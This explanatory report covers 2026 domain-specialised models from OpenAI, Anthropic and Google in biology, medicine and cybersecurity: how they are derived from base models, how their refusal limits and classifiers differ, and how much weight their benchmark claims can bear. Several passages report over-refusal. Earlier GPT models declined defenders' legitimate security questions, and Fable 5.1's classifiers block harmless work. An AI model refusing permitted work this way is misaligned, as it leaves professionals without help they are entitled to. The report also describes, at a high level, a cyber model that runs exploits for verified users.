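# Domain-specialised models from frontier AI labs: how they are launched, tested before release and checked from outside

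## What is a domain-specialised model, and how is one made from a general model?

A domain-specialised model is an AI model that a developer releases under a separate name, or on separate terms of access, for one profession or one field of science. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers GPT-Rosalind to biologists and drug developers and GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who defend computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google have comparable releases. Nearly all of these products start from a general model, called the base model, that the same company already offers for writing, programming and everyday questions.

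How much a specialised model differs from the general model it is made from varies between launches. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-Rosalind on additional biology data. For the next version, it reportedly did no further training and changed only what the model will answer and for whom. Both versions have the same product name, so understanding a launch requires knowing which part of the system the developer changed. Explaining that requires a few terms.

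### The parts a developer can change

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the learned numbers, commonly billions of them, that determine how it responds. During training, a program gives the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning continues the process from a finished model, on a narrower set of data or tasks, and produces a new set of weights. Software can also give a model information without changing its weights, by looking up a paper or a gene sequence and adding it to the text the model processes before answering.

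Developers also train their models to decline certain requests, and the line between what a model answers and what it declines is called its refusal boundary. Part of that boundary is in the model's weights, because training on many examples of refusals makes a model refuse similar requests later. Another part is often set by a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks the risky ones. A virologist whose question goes unanswered may not be able to tell which of the two was responsible. Changing the boundary in the weights requires another round of training, while an engineer can loosen a classifier for one customer and leave it strict for another.

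Launch announcements also use the terms "benchmark" and "system card". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Google calls its equivalent a model card.

Specialised AI is older than chatbots. Google's DeepMind laboratory trained AlphaFold specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, without building on a general language model. In 2021, OpenAI instead made Codex (a name it now uses for its coding app) by training a GPT-3 model further on computer code, and in 2022 Google adapted its general PaLM model to medical questions as Med-PaLM. Like Codex and Med-PaLM, most of the specialised models launched in 2026 are adapted from general models.

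### Further training on the subject

The simplest way to specialise a model is to train it further on the subject. OpenAI had done this on a small scale before GPT-Rosalind. *Accelerating life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-4b micro, an experimental model that began as a scaled-down version of the general model GPT-4o. OpenAI then trained it on a dataset of mostly protein sequences, with some biological text and three-dimensional structure data. With Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up, OpenAI used the resulting model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells.

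GPT-Rosalind followed as a product on 16 April 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), calls the model "purpose-built" and credits it with better use of scientific tools and a deeper grasp of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. The post names neither the base model nor a system card. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds only that OpenAI built it on its newest internal models. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4 and reported a lead on six of eleven tasks in one benchmark. If the base model was newer than GPT-5.4, some of that lead may have come from the base rather than from any biology training.

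The documentation improved with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released on 3 June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained it "incrementally" from GPT-5.5 on life-science data. OpenAI also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI's mainstream models, it has no automated monitor that blocks suspect answers in real time. OpenAI relies instead on choosing its customers and reviewing their use. Outside biology, OpenAI says the model has capabilities comparable to GPT-5.5's and the same model-level safety training.

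So three things changed at once (subject knowledge, trained refusals and outer filters), and a user who finds GPT-Rosalind-5.5 more helpful than GPT-5.5 cannot easily tell which is responsible. The system card offers some evidence that the added knowledge is real but narrow. On a laboratory-protocol test that OpenAI built from proprietary data, the specialised model scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for its base. It did worse than its base on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and OpenAI notes that it had not specifically trained the model on virology. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning improves performance on the topics it covers and does little for neighbouring ones, although the lower score on a single virology test is thin support.

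Much of what customers gained in June came from the base model. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, lists GPT-5.5's coding and tool-use abilities first among what the update combined.

### Training a model to refuse less

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's main aim was to remove refusals. Defenders testing a network need the same knowledge as attackers breaking into it, so a general model that refuses attackers' questions also refuses many of the defenders' questions. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to be "cyber-permissive". OpenAI said the model was less likely to refuse legitimate security work and had new capabilities, including binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

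It is hard to tell whether that last item was a new skill or a newly permitted one. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks that ordinary GPT-5.5 would do for verified defenders once its classifiers refused them less often, so permission seems to have been the obstacle for the newer model at least.

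OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. It described the model as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and said it did not intend a significant rise in capability over GPT-5.5, nor expect the new model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation.

An example in the same post shows both ways of moving a refusal boundary. A user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, widely used web software. Under default settings, the chat gets flagged, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. A user enrolled in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, gets a vulnerable test server, a working exploit and instructions. If asked to run the exploit against a live address, GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber does it.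 The change OpenAI describes between default and verified access to GPT-5.5 is in the classifiers, while GPT-5.5-Cyber required further training. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate the design but do not measure how often the models behave this way. The company recommends GPT-5.5 with verified access as the starting point for most security teams, and keeps GPT-5.5-Cyber for work where that version may still refuse, such as authorised break-in tests.

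### The same weights under different limits

A developer can also sell one model under two names without changing the weights. Anthropic did so on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable 5 user sends certain requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or tries to extract the model's abilities to train a rival, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 drops some of these safeguards. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* relays Anthropic's description of the safeguards as a configuration applied when the model is used, separate from the weights. Anthropic published one system card for both models.

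The successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, arrived on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with "identical model weights". Only the terms of access make Mythos 5.1 a biology or security model. A vetted life-science organisation can have the biology limits relaxed through one verification programme, and Anthropic planned to relax the cyber limits through another "in the near future". The difference is large enough for professionals to notice, because Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless and borderline work, which Anthropic acknowledges and accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin.

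OpenAI moved GPT-Rosalind to this method on 30 October. According to Infobae's news article *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which covers that day's system card, GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model. OpenAI added no training data and did no new fine-tuning, but it changed the limit on what the model answers and who can use it. The claim about the weights is OpenAI's own, and customers cannot confirm it because they use the model through OpenAI's servers and cannot see the weights.

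If GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, as claimed, comparing them shows unusually clearly how refusals affect a test score. OpenAI tested both on questions about biological risk that it had written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Refusals earned no credit, and the most frequent of 32 answers counted as the model's answer. On that basis, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%. A reader who saw only those two scores might well conclude that OpenAI had taught the specialised model more biology.

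Something outside the model's weights must cause the difference, such as standing instructions placed before the user's question or a looser filter, but Infobae does not report which. The older GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse, turned down only 1.8% of the same questions. Retraining may therefore reduce refusals more than outside settings do, though the comparison is rough because the two models have different bases.

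### Tools around a general model

Some products aimed at a profession involve no new model. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes Claude Science, launched on 30 June, as an app. Its coordinating agent (a model that plans and carries out a task in steps) has more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and structural biology. When a scientist asks a question in plain language, the coordinator and its helper agents query databases, write and run the analysis code, and return a figure with the code that made it. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. The app can also call specialised models from outside Anthropic, including OpenFold3 for protein structures. It runs on a laboratory's own computers, so large or sensitive datasets can stay there, and only the context for each step goes to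 Claude.

The biological expertise in such a product is largely in the databases, the skills and the outside models. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that the app cut the time for one kind of genetic analysis to about a tenth, and his group validated the results independently. This is a customer's testimony in the seller's announcement, but it suggests that a general model well connected to these resources can be very useful to a specialist.

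OpenAI's counterpart is its Life Sciences research plugin for Codex, which links a model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI released the plugin for free in April, alongside GPT-Rosalind. All users can run it with OpenAI's general models, but only approved enterprise customers can run it with GPT-Rosalind. When Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, asked what the specialised model adds in that setting, Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research, pointed first to its deeper knowledge of the domain. Anyone with access to both kinds of model could compare them by running each with the same tools.

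The names do not clearly separate the model from its tools. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, describes Rosalind as the company's "life sciences brand", which covers both the GPT-Rosalind model and a workspace called Rosalind Workbench.

### Small and open-weight specialists

Google has specialised some of its smaller models. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) presented a security model that Google fine-tuned from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and cheap general model, to find, confirm and patch software flaws. They argue for a small model because a large program has an enormous number of paths where a flaw might hide. One call to an expensive model covers few of them, whereas similar money buys many calls to a cheap model, each exploring a different path. Google's CodeMender, the software that directs the search, calls the model repeatedly and merges the findings into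 one report.

In a test on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the specialised model found 55 distinct confirmed issues, while ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 with the same number of calls. The margin is modest and the test was Google's own, but few launch posts compare a specialised model directly with its base.

The successor is harder to classify. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, from September, describes two variants "powered by the same foundational intelligence", with more permissive limits for the Cyber variant. That wording resembles Anthropic's account of Fable and Mythos, but Google does not say that the weights are identical. It also says that it prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them in the Cyber model, which might mean separate training. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), does not mention the Cyber variant. Google's *Proactive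 cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a programme through which customers can pair the model with CodeMender.

Unlike the models above, MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, has open weights, which developers can download and run on their own machines. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google trained variants of its general open model, Gemma 3, on medical text and images. For the versions that handle images, it first separately trained the component that turns a picture into numbers, using medical data with patients' identities removed, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin and eyes. Google lists MedGemma 1 in sizes of 4 billion and 27 billion weights, and the newer MedGemma 1.5 at 4 billion.

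Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced the update on 13 January in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) by Google Research and Google DeepMind lists what further training added: interpreting three-dimensional CT and MRI scans and whole microscope slides of tissue, marking where a structure lies in an image, comparing a patient's chest X-rays over time, and better handling of laboratory reports and health records. The earlier MedGemma did not cover several of these kinds of input, so in this case specialisation widened the range of inputs the model can take.

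Open weights also reduce what a developer can control. Once a hospital runs MedGemma on its own servers, Google has no classifier between the model and the user and no account to suspend, so its only remaining control is the licence. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* reports that Google regards the models as starting points that need validation and warns against using their output directly for diagnosis or treatment. Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration has nonetheless used MedGemma on more than 30,000 pathology reports from lung cancer surgery.

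In the September documents, developers report testing general models on law and finance. Google reports results for ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash on a finance benchmark and a legal benchmark, and Anthropic tested its 5.1 model on legal and healthcare tasks.

The table lists the 2026 launches by date. "None named" means the launch post mentions no system card or model card for the product.

| Launch | Date (2026) | Developer | What changed | Who can use it | Safety document |
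|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 13 January | Google | Further training of an open model on medical data | Anyone who accepts the licence | Model card and technical report |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | OpenAI | Fine-tuning of GPT-5.4 for fewer refusals and some new security skills | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | None named |
| GPT-Rosalind | 16 April | OpenAI | Optimised for life-science work; base model not named | Qualified US enterprises; eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September | None named |
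| Life Sciences plugin | 16 April | OpenAI | Tools and data sources around existing models | All Codex users | None named |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | OpenAI | Training mainly for permissiveness | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in limited preview | None named |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 3 June | OpenAI | Further training of GPT-5.5 on life-science data; fewer refusals | Approved organisations | Own system card |
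| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Anthropic, as reported by Axios | Same model as Fable 5, some safeguards lifted | Small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | System card shared with Fable 5 |
| Claude Science | 30 June | Anthropic | App with tools and connectors around Claude | Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers | None named |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Google, as described by Popa and Flynn | Fine-tuning of a small general model | Governments and trusted partners | None named |
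| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic | Same weights as Fable 5.1, looser limits | Vetted individuals and organisations | System card shared with Fable 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | September | Google | Shared core with 3.8 Flash, looser cyber limits | Trusted defenders | None named; the 3.8 Flash model card omits it |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October | OpenAI, as reported by Infobae | Same weights as GPT-6 Astra, fewer refusals | Approved organisations | Own system card |

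### Why companies launch them

Complaints from professionals are one documented reason for releasing a separate model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, some of its security partners had found that earlier GPT models sometimes refused questions with both defensive and offensive uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. A separate release lets a company loosen the limits for people it has checked without changing the public version. In Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, gave a similar reason for limiting access to GPT-Rosalind, saying the company wanted as much use as possible while reducing the potential for misuse.

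Developers disagree about how widely to give access. In April, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it had judged too dangerous for wide release. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams to its verification programme. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

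Labs also have a commercial reason to offer specialised models. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind with Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its customers, enlisted consultancies such as McKinsey to help install it, and began charging published prices on 5 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* calls that product a revenue bet ahead of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. A pharmaceutical company may find it easier to buy a product that is named after a scientist, is already used by its peers and has controls written for its industry than to buy a general chatbot, even where the weights are the same. None of the companies describes the appeal this way.

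### How much is only a new name?

A sceptic could argue, largely from the developers' own statements, that some of these launches are mainly new labels on general models. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind-6 reportedly has the same weights as Astra, and Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1. The announcements can also be hard to understand. In his link post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026), who writes about language models for a technical readership, found the GPT-5.4-Cyber announcement "difficult to follow".

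The sceptic is right about the weights of Mythos 5.1 and, if Infobae's account is accurate, of GPT-Rosalind-6. Customers can still benefit, because a model that answers a toxicologist's question is more useful to her than the same model declining it. The refusal rates for GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra suggest that this difference is large, at least for questions close to dangerous biology. But the new name doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows more biology.

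GPT-Rosalind-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and MedGemma are different because their developers trained them on their subjects, but the advantage from that training may not last long. GPT-Rosalind-6, which uses a general model's weights with no Rosalind-specific training, overtook GPT-Rosalind-5.5 within five months. It won by wide margins on OpenAI's three life-science tests (49.6% against 28.9% in medicinal chemistry, for instance), Infobae reports. The figures are OpenAI's own, at the highest reasoning budget it tried, and differences in how strictly the models refuse requests may account for a little of the gap.

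OpenAI has made a similar claim about specialised models like AlphaFold, which are not built on a general model. In *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI says its latest general models matched or outperformed specialised protein models on most of its computational tests, using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. But the general models were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures, and specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates for laboratory testing.

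## How do the labs measure what a specialised model can do?

Developers mainly use benchmark scores to support claims that a specialised model is good at its subject. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was given, what it had to produce and who graded the result. Between April and October 2026, OpenAI reported results for the GPT-Rosalind series on seven tests. BixBench and LABBench2 are public benchmarks. OpenAI designed LifeSciBench, GeneBench, MedChemBench and Labwork Bench, and ran the seventh test privately with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies with AI.

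### The public benchmarks

BixBench tests bioinformatics (analysing biological data with software). The model receives data files and a question, runs its own analysis and gives an answer, which a grader compares with a known correct one. At the April launch, OpenAI claimed the best result of any model with a published score. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports scores from OpenAI's chart of 0.751 for GPT-Rosalind and 0.732 for GPT-5.4. These are "pass@1" scores, the fraction of questions a model gets right in one attempt. The other companies' models are harder to place because The Decoder's text and picture caption give different scores for xAI's Grok 4.2 (0.698 and 0.728).

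LABBench2 covers a wider range of research tasks, such as finding literature, querying databases, manipulating genetic sequences and designing laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of its 11 tasks. That count is almost no evidence that GPT-Rosalind is better, because if two models were equally good and never tied, each would have a 50% chance of winning at least six tasks. The size of the lead on particular tasks matters more, and OpenAI picked out CloningQA as the most notable improvement. In CloningQA, the model has to design all the DNA and enzyme reagents for molecular cloning, in which biologists insert a piece of DNA into a cell and have the cell copy it.

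### How much of a gap is chance?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written. A model would score slightly differently on another sample of the same kind and difficulty. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a test with right and wrong answers, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the fraction the model got right and n is the number of questions.

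BixBench has about 200 questions, so a score near 0.75 has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 0.03. Using the common rule of two standard errors either way, a score of 0.751 is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.81. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.043 if their errors are independent. GPT-Rosalind's lead of 0.019 over GPT-5.4 is less than half of that, and amounts to about four questions out of 200.

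The exact size of the benchmark hardly affects this conclusion. With 300 questions, the standard error of each score would still be 0.025, and the benchmark would need more than 4,000 questions for a lead of 0.019 to reach two standard errors of the difference.

Both models answered the same questions, so they share some of the luck, which works in OpenAI's favour. The comparison then depends on the questions that only one model solved. The lead would look like chance if GPT-Rosalind alone solved twelve questions and GPT-5.4 alone solved eight, but it would be somewhat more convincing if GPT-Rosalind alone solved four and GPT-5.4 alone solved none. OpenAI's launch post has no question-by-question results, so a reader cannot do this calculation. The lead may be real, but the two scores alone are weak evidence for it.

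### The best of ten attempts

OpenAI's test with Dyno used unpublished RNA sequences, so they could not have been in any model's training data. In the prediction task, the model had to estimate from an RNA sequence how well the molecule performs its function. In the generation task, it had to produce sequences of its own. OpenAI ran the model in its Codex app and compared the results with 57 past scores from human experts in AI and biology. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction, with at most two scores higher, and around the 84th on generation, with about nine higher.

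OpenAI does not explain in its post how the best of the ten submissions was chosen, which affects how impressive the ranking is. If the model, or a scientist working with it, picked one before learning the results, a customer could do the same, and the ranking would be a fair guide to what the customer would get. If OpenAI or Dyno instead graded all ten and kept the highest-scoring one, a customer with a new RNA problem could not repeat that step, because they would have no answer key.

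Keeping the highest of several graded attempts can raise a model's score considerably. If a model clears some bar on 10% of its attempts, it has a 65% chance of clearing it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10).

The same arithmetic applies to percentiles. If a model's submissions were spread exactly like the experts' scores, each would have a 5% chance of landing above the 95th percentile, and ten independent submissions would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. The best of the ten would typically land near the 93rd percentile. Under these assumptions, GPT-Rosalind's generation result is a little lower than one would expect from the best of ten random draws from the experts' scores.

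This is the reading least favourable to GPT-Rosalind. Ten submissions from one model tend to be similar, so extra attempts help less than the calculation assumes. Some of the experts may also have had several attempts. On the Dyno tasks, the model could perform anywhere from roughly as well as an ordinary specialist to much better, and even the lower end would be a notable result on unpublished data.

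### The tests that OpenAI designed

OpenAI introduced four tests of its own with the June update, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the largest, LifeSciBench, which has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with PhD-level training and experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. Each task resembles a request to a knowledgeable colleague. The model receives a question, often with figures, spreadsheets or sequence files attached, and writes a free-form answer. Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and in 98.3% of their ratings they agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work.

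Free-form answers are hard to grade, so the scientists wrote a rubric for each task, listing the specific points a good answer should contain. The rubrics have 19,020 points in total, about 25 per task. A rubric might give credit for the right calculation and separate credit for noticing a weakness in the assay (the laboratory measurement) behind the data. A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the credit.

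Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Buntz that GPT-5.5 grades the answers using the experts' rubrics. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models being ranked and the base of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It might give higher marks to answers written in a style like its own. The detailed rubrics reduce this risk, and any such bias would probably distort comparisons with other companies' models more than the comparison between the two OpenAI models. OpenAI could check for it by having human experts mark a sample of the same answers.

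OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of LifeSciBench tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. With 750 tasks, the standard error of this gap is about 2.4 percentage points, so a lead of more than ten points is very unlikely to be chance. Some comparisons within individual categories are much less certain. OpenAI reports the highest pass rate in scientific communication, 71.1% against 56.3%, but that category has only nine tasks, and OpenAI advises caution.

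The specialised model is still weak on some types of task. Its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only tasks but 28.1% on tasks with attached files or web links. It passed only 14.8% of tasks that required a number and 24.0% of those that required an exact sequence or structure. OpenAI notes that exact answers are easier to mark wrong, but also that researchers often need them. For example, a DNA sequence with a small error may be useless in the laboratory.

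The other three tests are narrower. In GeneBench, the model works as an agent on realistic genomic data. It has to plan an analysis, check the data's quality, build a statistical model, make corrections and reach an answer that could inform a decision. Labwork Bench starts from changes that scientists made to their laboratory protocols, and the model has to connect each change with its effect on the experiment. OpenAI says these data cannot have leaked into training because they are proprietary.

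MedChemBench tests models on medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into drugs. OpenAI said in June that the benchmark included reading chemical structures from images, predicting a compound's potency and toxicity, choosing which compound to develop, and working backwards from a molecule to a way of making it (retrosynthesis).

In the table, the BixBench figures come from OpenAI's chart, as reported by The Decoder, the June figures are OpenAI's own, and the October figures come from Infobae's account of the GPT-Rosalind-6 system card.

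| Test | When reported (2026) | Specialised model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench | April | GPT-Rosalind: 0.751 | GPT-5.4: 0.732 |
| LABBench2 | April | GPT-Rosalind: ahead on 6 of 11 tasks | GPT-5.4 |
| MedChemBench | 3 June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 27.5% | GPT-5.5: 25.1% |
| GeneBench | 3 June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 21.6% | GPT-5.5: 20.4% |
| Labwork Bench | 3 June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 63.2% | GPT-5.5: 55.8% |
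| LifeSciBench | 3 June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 63.4% | GPT-5.5: 58.8% |
| LifeSciBench, pass rate | 17 June | GPT-Rosalind: 36.1% | GPT-5.5: 25.7% |
| Medicinal chemistry | October | GPT-Rosalind-6: 49.6% | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 28.9% |
| Genomic data analysis | October | GPT-Rosalind-6: 37.7% | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 16.7% |
| Tasks from practising scientists (LifeSciBench) | October | GPT-Rosalind-6: 61.3% | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 44.0% |

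### One model with several scores

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 appears in the table with three different results on LifeSciBench: 63.4%, 36.1% and 44.0%. OpenAI reported the first two only two weeks apart.

The most likely explanation for those two figures is that they measure different things. In its 17 June post, OpenAI distinguishes the pass rate from an average score that gives credit for each rubric point, even if the answer fails overall. The two can differ widely because models often complete only part of a task. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but still earned at least half of the credit. The 63.4% looks like an average score, although OpenAI labels it pass@1 in the system card, which would normally mean the share of tasks solved in full. The 44.0% in October could be a pass rate when the model had more time to reason, or the result of a revised set of tasks. OpenAI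 would have to confirm either explanation.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5's genomics score also fell, from 21.6% in the June document to 16.7% in the October one, though the model should be the same and the test is similar. This unexplained drop of 4.9 points is about four times the 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 that OpenAI advertised in June. Comparing only scores from the same document is safer, because OpenAI presumably tested both models in the same way there.

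### Which comparison shows the effect of specialisation?

Measuring what specialisation adds requires comparing the specialised model with its base on the same test under the same conditions, as the June system card does. The added training, together with fewer refusals, raised scores by 1.2 points in genomics, 2.4 in medicinal chemistry and 7.4 on Labwork Bench. OpenAI does not give the number of questions in these tests in the card, so readers cannot work out the standard errors. A lead of 7.4 points would be about one and a half standard errors if Labwork Bench had 200 questions, and more than three if it had 1,000.

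The October gains are much larger, between 17 and 21 points on each of the three tests, but they are not evidence for specialisation. They measure GPT-Rosalind-6 against its predecessor, and GPT-Rosalind-6 reportedly had no biology training of its own, so nearly all of the improvement must come from GPT-6 Astra or from the test conditions.

A customer choosing between GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra needs to know how often Astra turns down ordinary drug-discovery work, and comparing the two on these tests would show this. OpenAI says they have the same weights, so any clear difference in their results would come from GPT-Rosalind-6's looser limits on what it answers. Infobae reports a comparison with Astra for questions about biological risk, but for the three tests of useful work it reports only the comparison with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections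 on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, but none on Labwork Bench. Of the four tests of useful work in the June system card, the specialised model had its largest lead over its base on Labwork Bench.

### Why 49.6% became 83.3%

In November, OpenAI published MedChemBench as a standalone benchmark. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 83.3%. In October, GPT-Rosalind-6 had scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry. If both models have the same weights, the difference cannot come from knowledge stored in those weights. OpenAI does not mention the October score in the November post, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

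Refusals would not explain GPT-Rosalind-6's lower score, because it refuses less than Astra and should therefore score at least as well. Reasoning effort is also an unlikely cause. OpenAI ran GPT-Rosalind-6 with the largest reasoning budget it tried, and Astra scored 83.3% at the xhigh setting and only 83.8% at the maximum.

A difference in scoring is a more likely explanation. OpenAI labelled its June medicinal chemistry results pass@1. Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% in June and 28.9% in October, so the two tests were probably much the same. The November benchmark gives partial credit, for example when a model's prediction of how strongly a compound blocks a protein is close to the measured value.

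Partial credit can raise a score a great deal. Suppose each problem has four parts and a model gets each part right 83% of the time, independently of the others. It earns 83% of the credit on average, but it gets all four parts right on only 47% of the problems (0.83⁴). The 47% is close to 49.6% partly by luck, since the choice of four parts is arbitrary. But the example shows that one model could produce both results without any change in ability.

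The content may have changed too. The June test included retrosynthesis, but OpenAI lists only four components for the November version: reconstructing molecular structures, explaining evidence, ranking or selecting compounds, and predicting their properties. Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing structures, but only about half of the credit for selecting compounds and predicting numerical values. It would score much lower on a version with more selection and prediction.

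The two figures most likely differ because both the scoring and the problems were different. OpenAI could settle this by running GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the November version. Until then, the two figures should not appear on the same chart.

The November benchmark is better documented than the June one. It has 99 problems from 117 papers and patents. One problem concerns compounds that block PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers study. The model receives the structures and earlier results, and must predict how strongly three related compounds block the protein in cells, how easily they cross a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes break them down. The experiments had shown a trade-off, in which one compound blocked the protein more strongly, while another crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly.

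### Budget, set-up and rivals

Several of the developer's choices can change a result even when the model stays the same. One is how much reasoning the model is allowed before it answers. Models produce text in small units called tokens, and using more of them for reasoning usually improves the answer but costs the customer more. A laboratory that runs GPT-Rosalind-6 on a cheaper setting than OpenAI used should expect somewhat lower scores than those from October.

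Measuring performance per token can also make a small gain look larger. On its product page, OpenAI advertises a 53.7% increase in performance per token on GeneBench. This figure follows from the June system card, in which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 21.6% with an average of 16,721 tokens and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4% with 24,270. The specialised model's score per token was therefore 1.537 times that of GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the increase comes from shorter output, which saves money for users who pay by the token. But a reader could easily mistake the 53.7% for an improvement in genomics, where the gain was 1.2 percentage points. On LifeSciBench, where the specialised model used slightly more tokens than its base model, the same calculation gives an increase of only 4.4%.

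A test's set-up can also differ from the product. Infobae reports that OpenAI ran the October genomics test in a configuration other than the one customers use, but does not report whether this helped or hurt the score. For an agent, the configuration includes the available software, the time limit and web access, any of which might affect the score. OpenAI provided a small example on the same day, when it corrected one of Astra's results on an outside biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original run had web search switched on, unlike the runs of the models it was compared with.

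Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. OpenAI's launch ranking on LifeSciBench included xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but no Claude model, as Buntz pointed out. Anthropic was selling Claude to scientists by the end of that month, so the ranking omitted an obvious competitor. The November results for MedChemBench cover eleven models, all from OpenAI. OpenAI's June claims of "industry-leading" performance are therefore less well supported than its claims of progress over its own earlier models.

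### Launches in health and cybersecurity

In health, OpenAI uses the rubric method for a different task, writing the next reply in a conversation about health. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for its HealthBench benchmark, introduced in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* claims state-of-the-art performance for a general model on a successor, HealthBench Pro. A first-place ranking doesn't show how far ahead a model is, and it may not last long when new models appear every few weeks.

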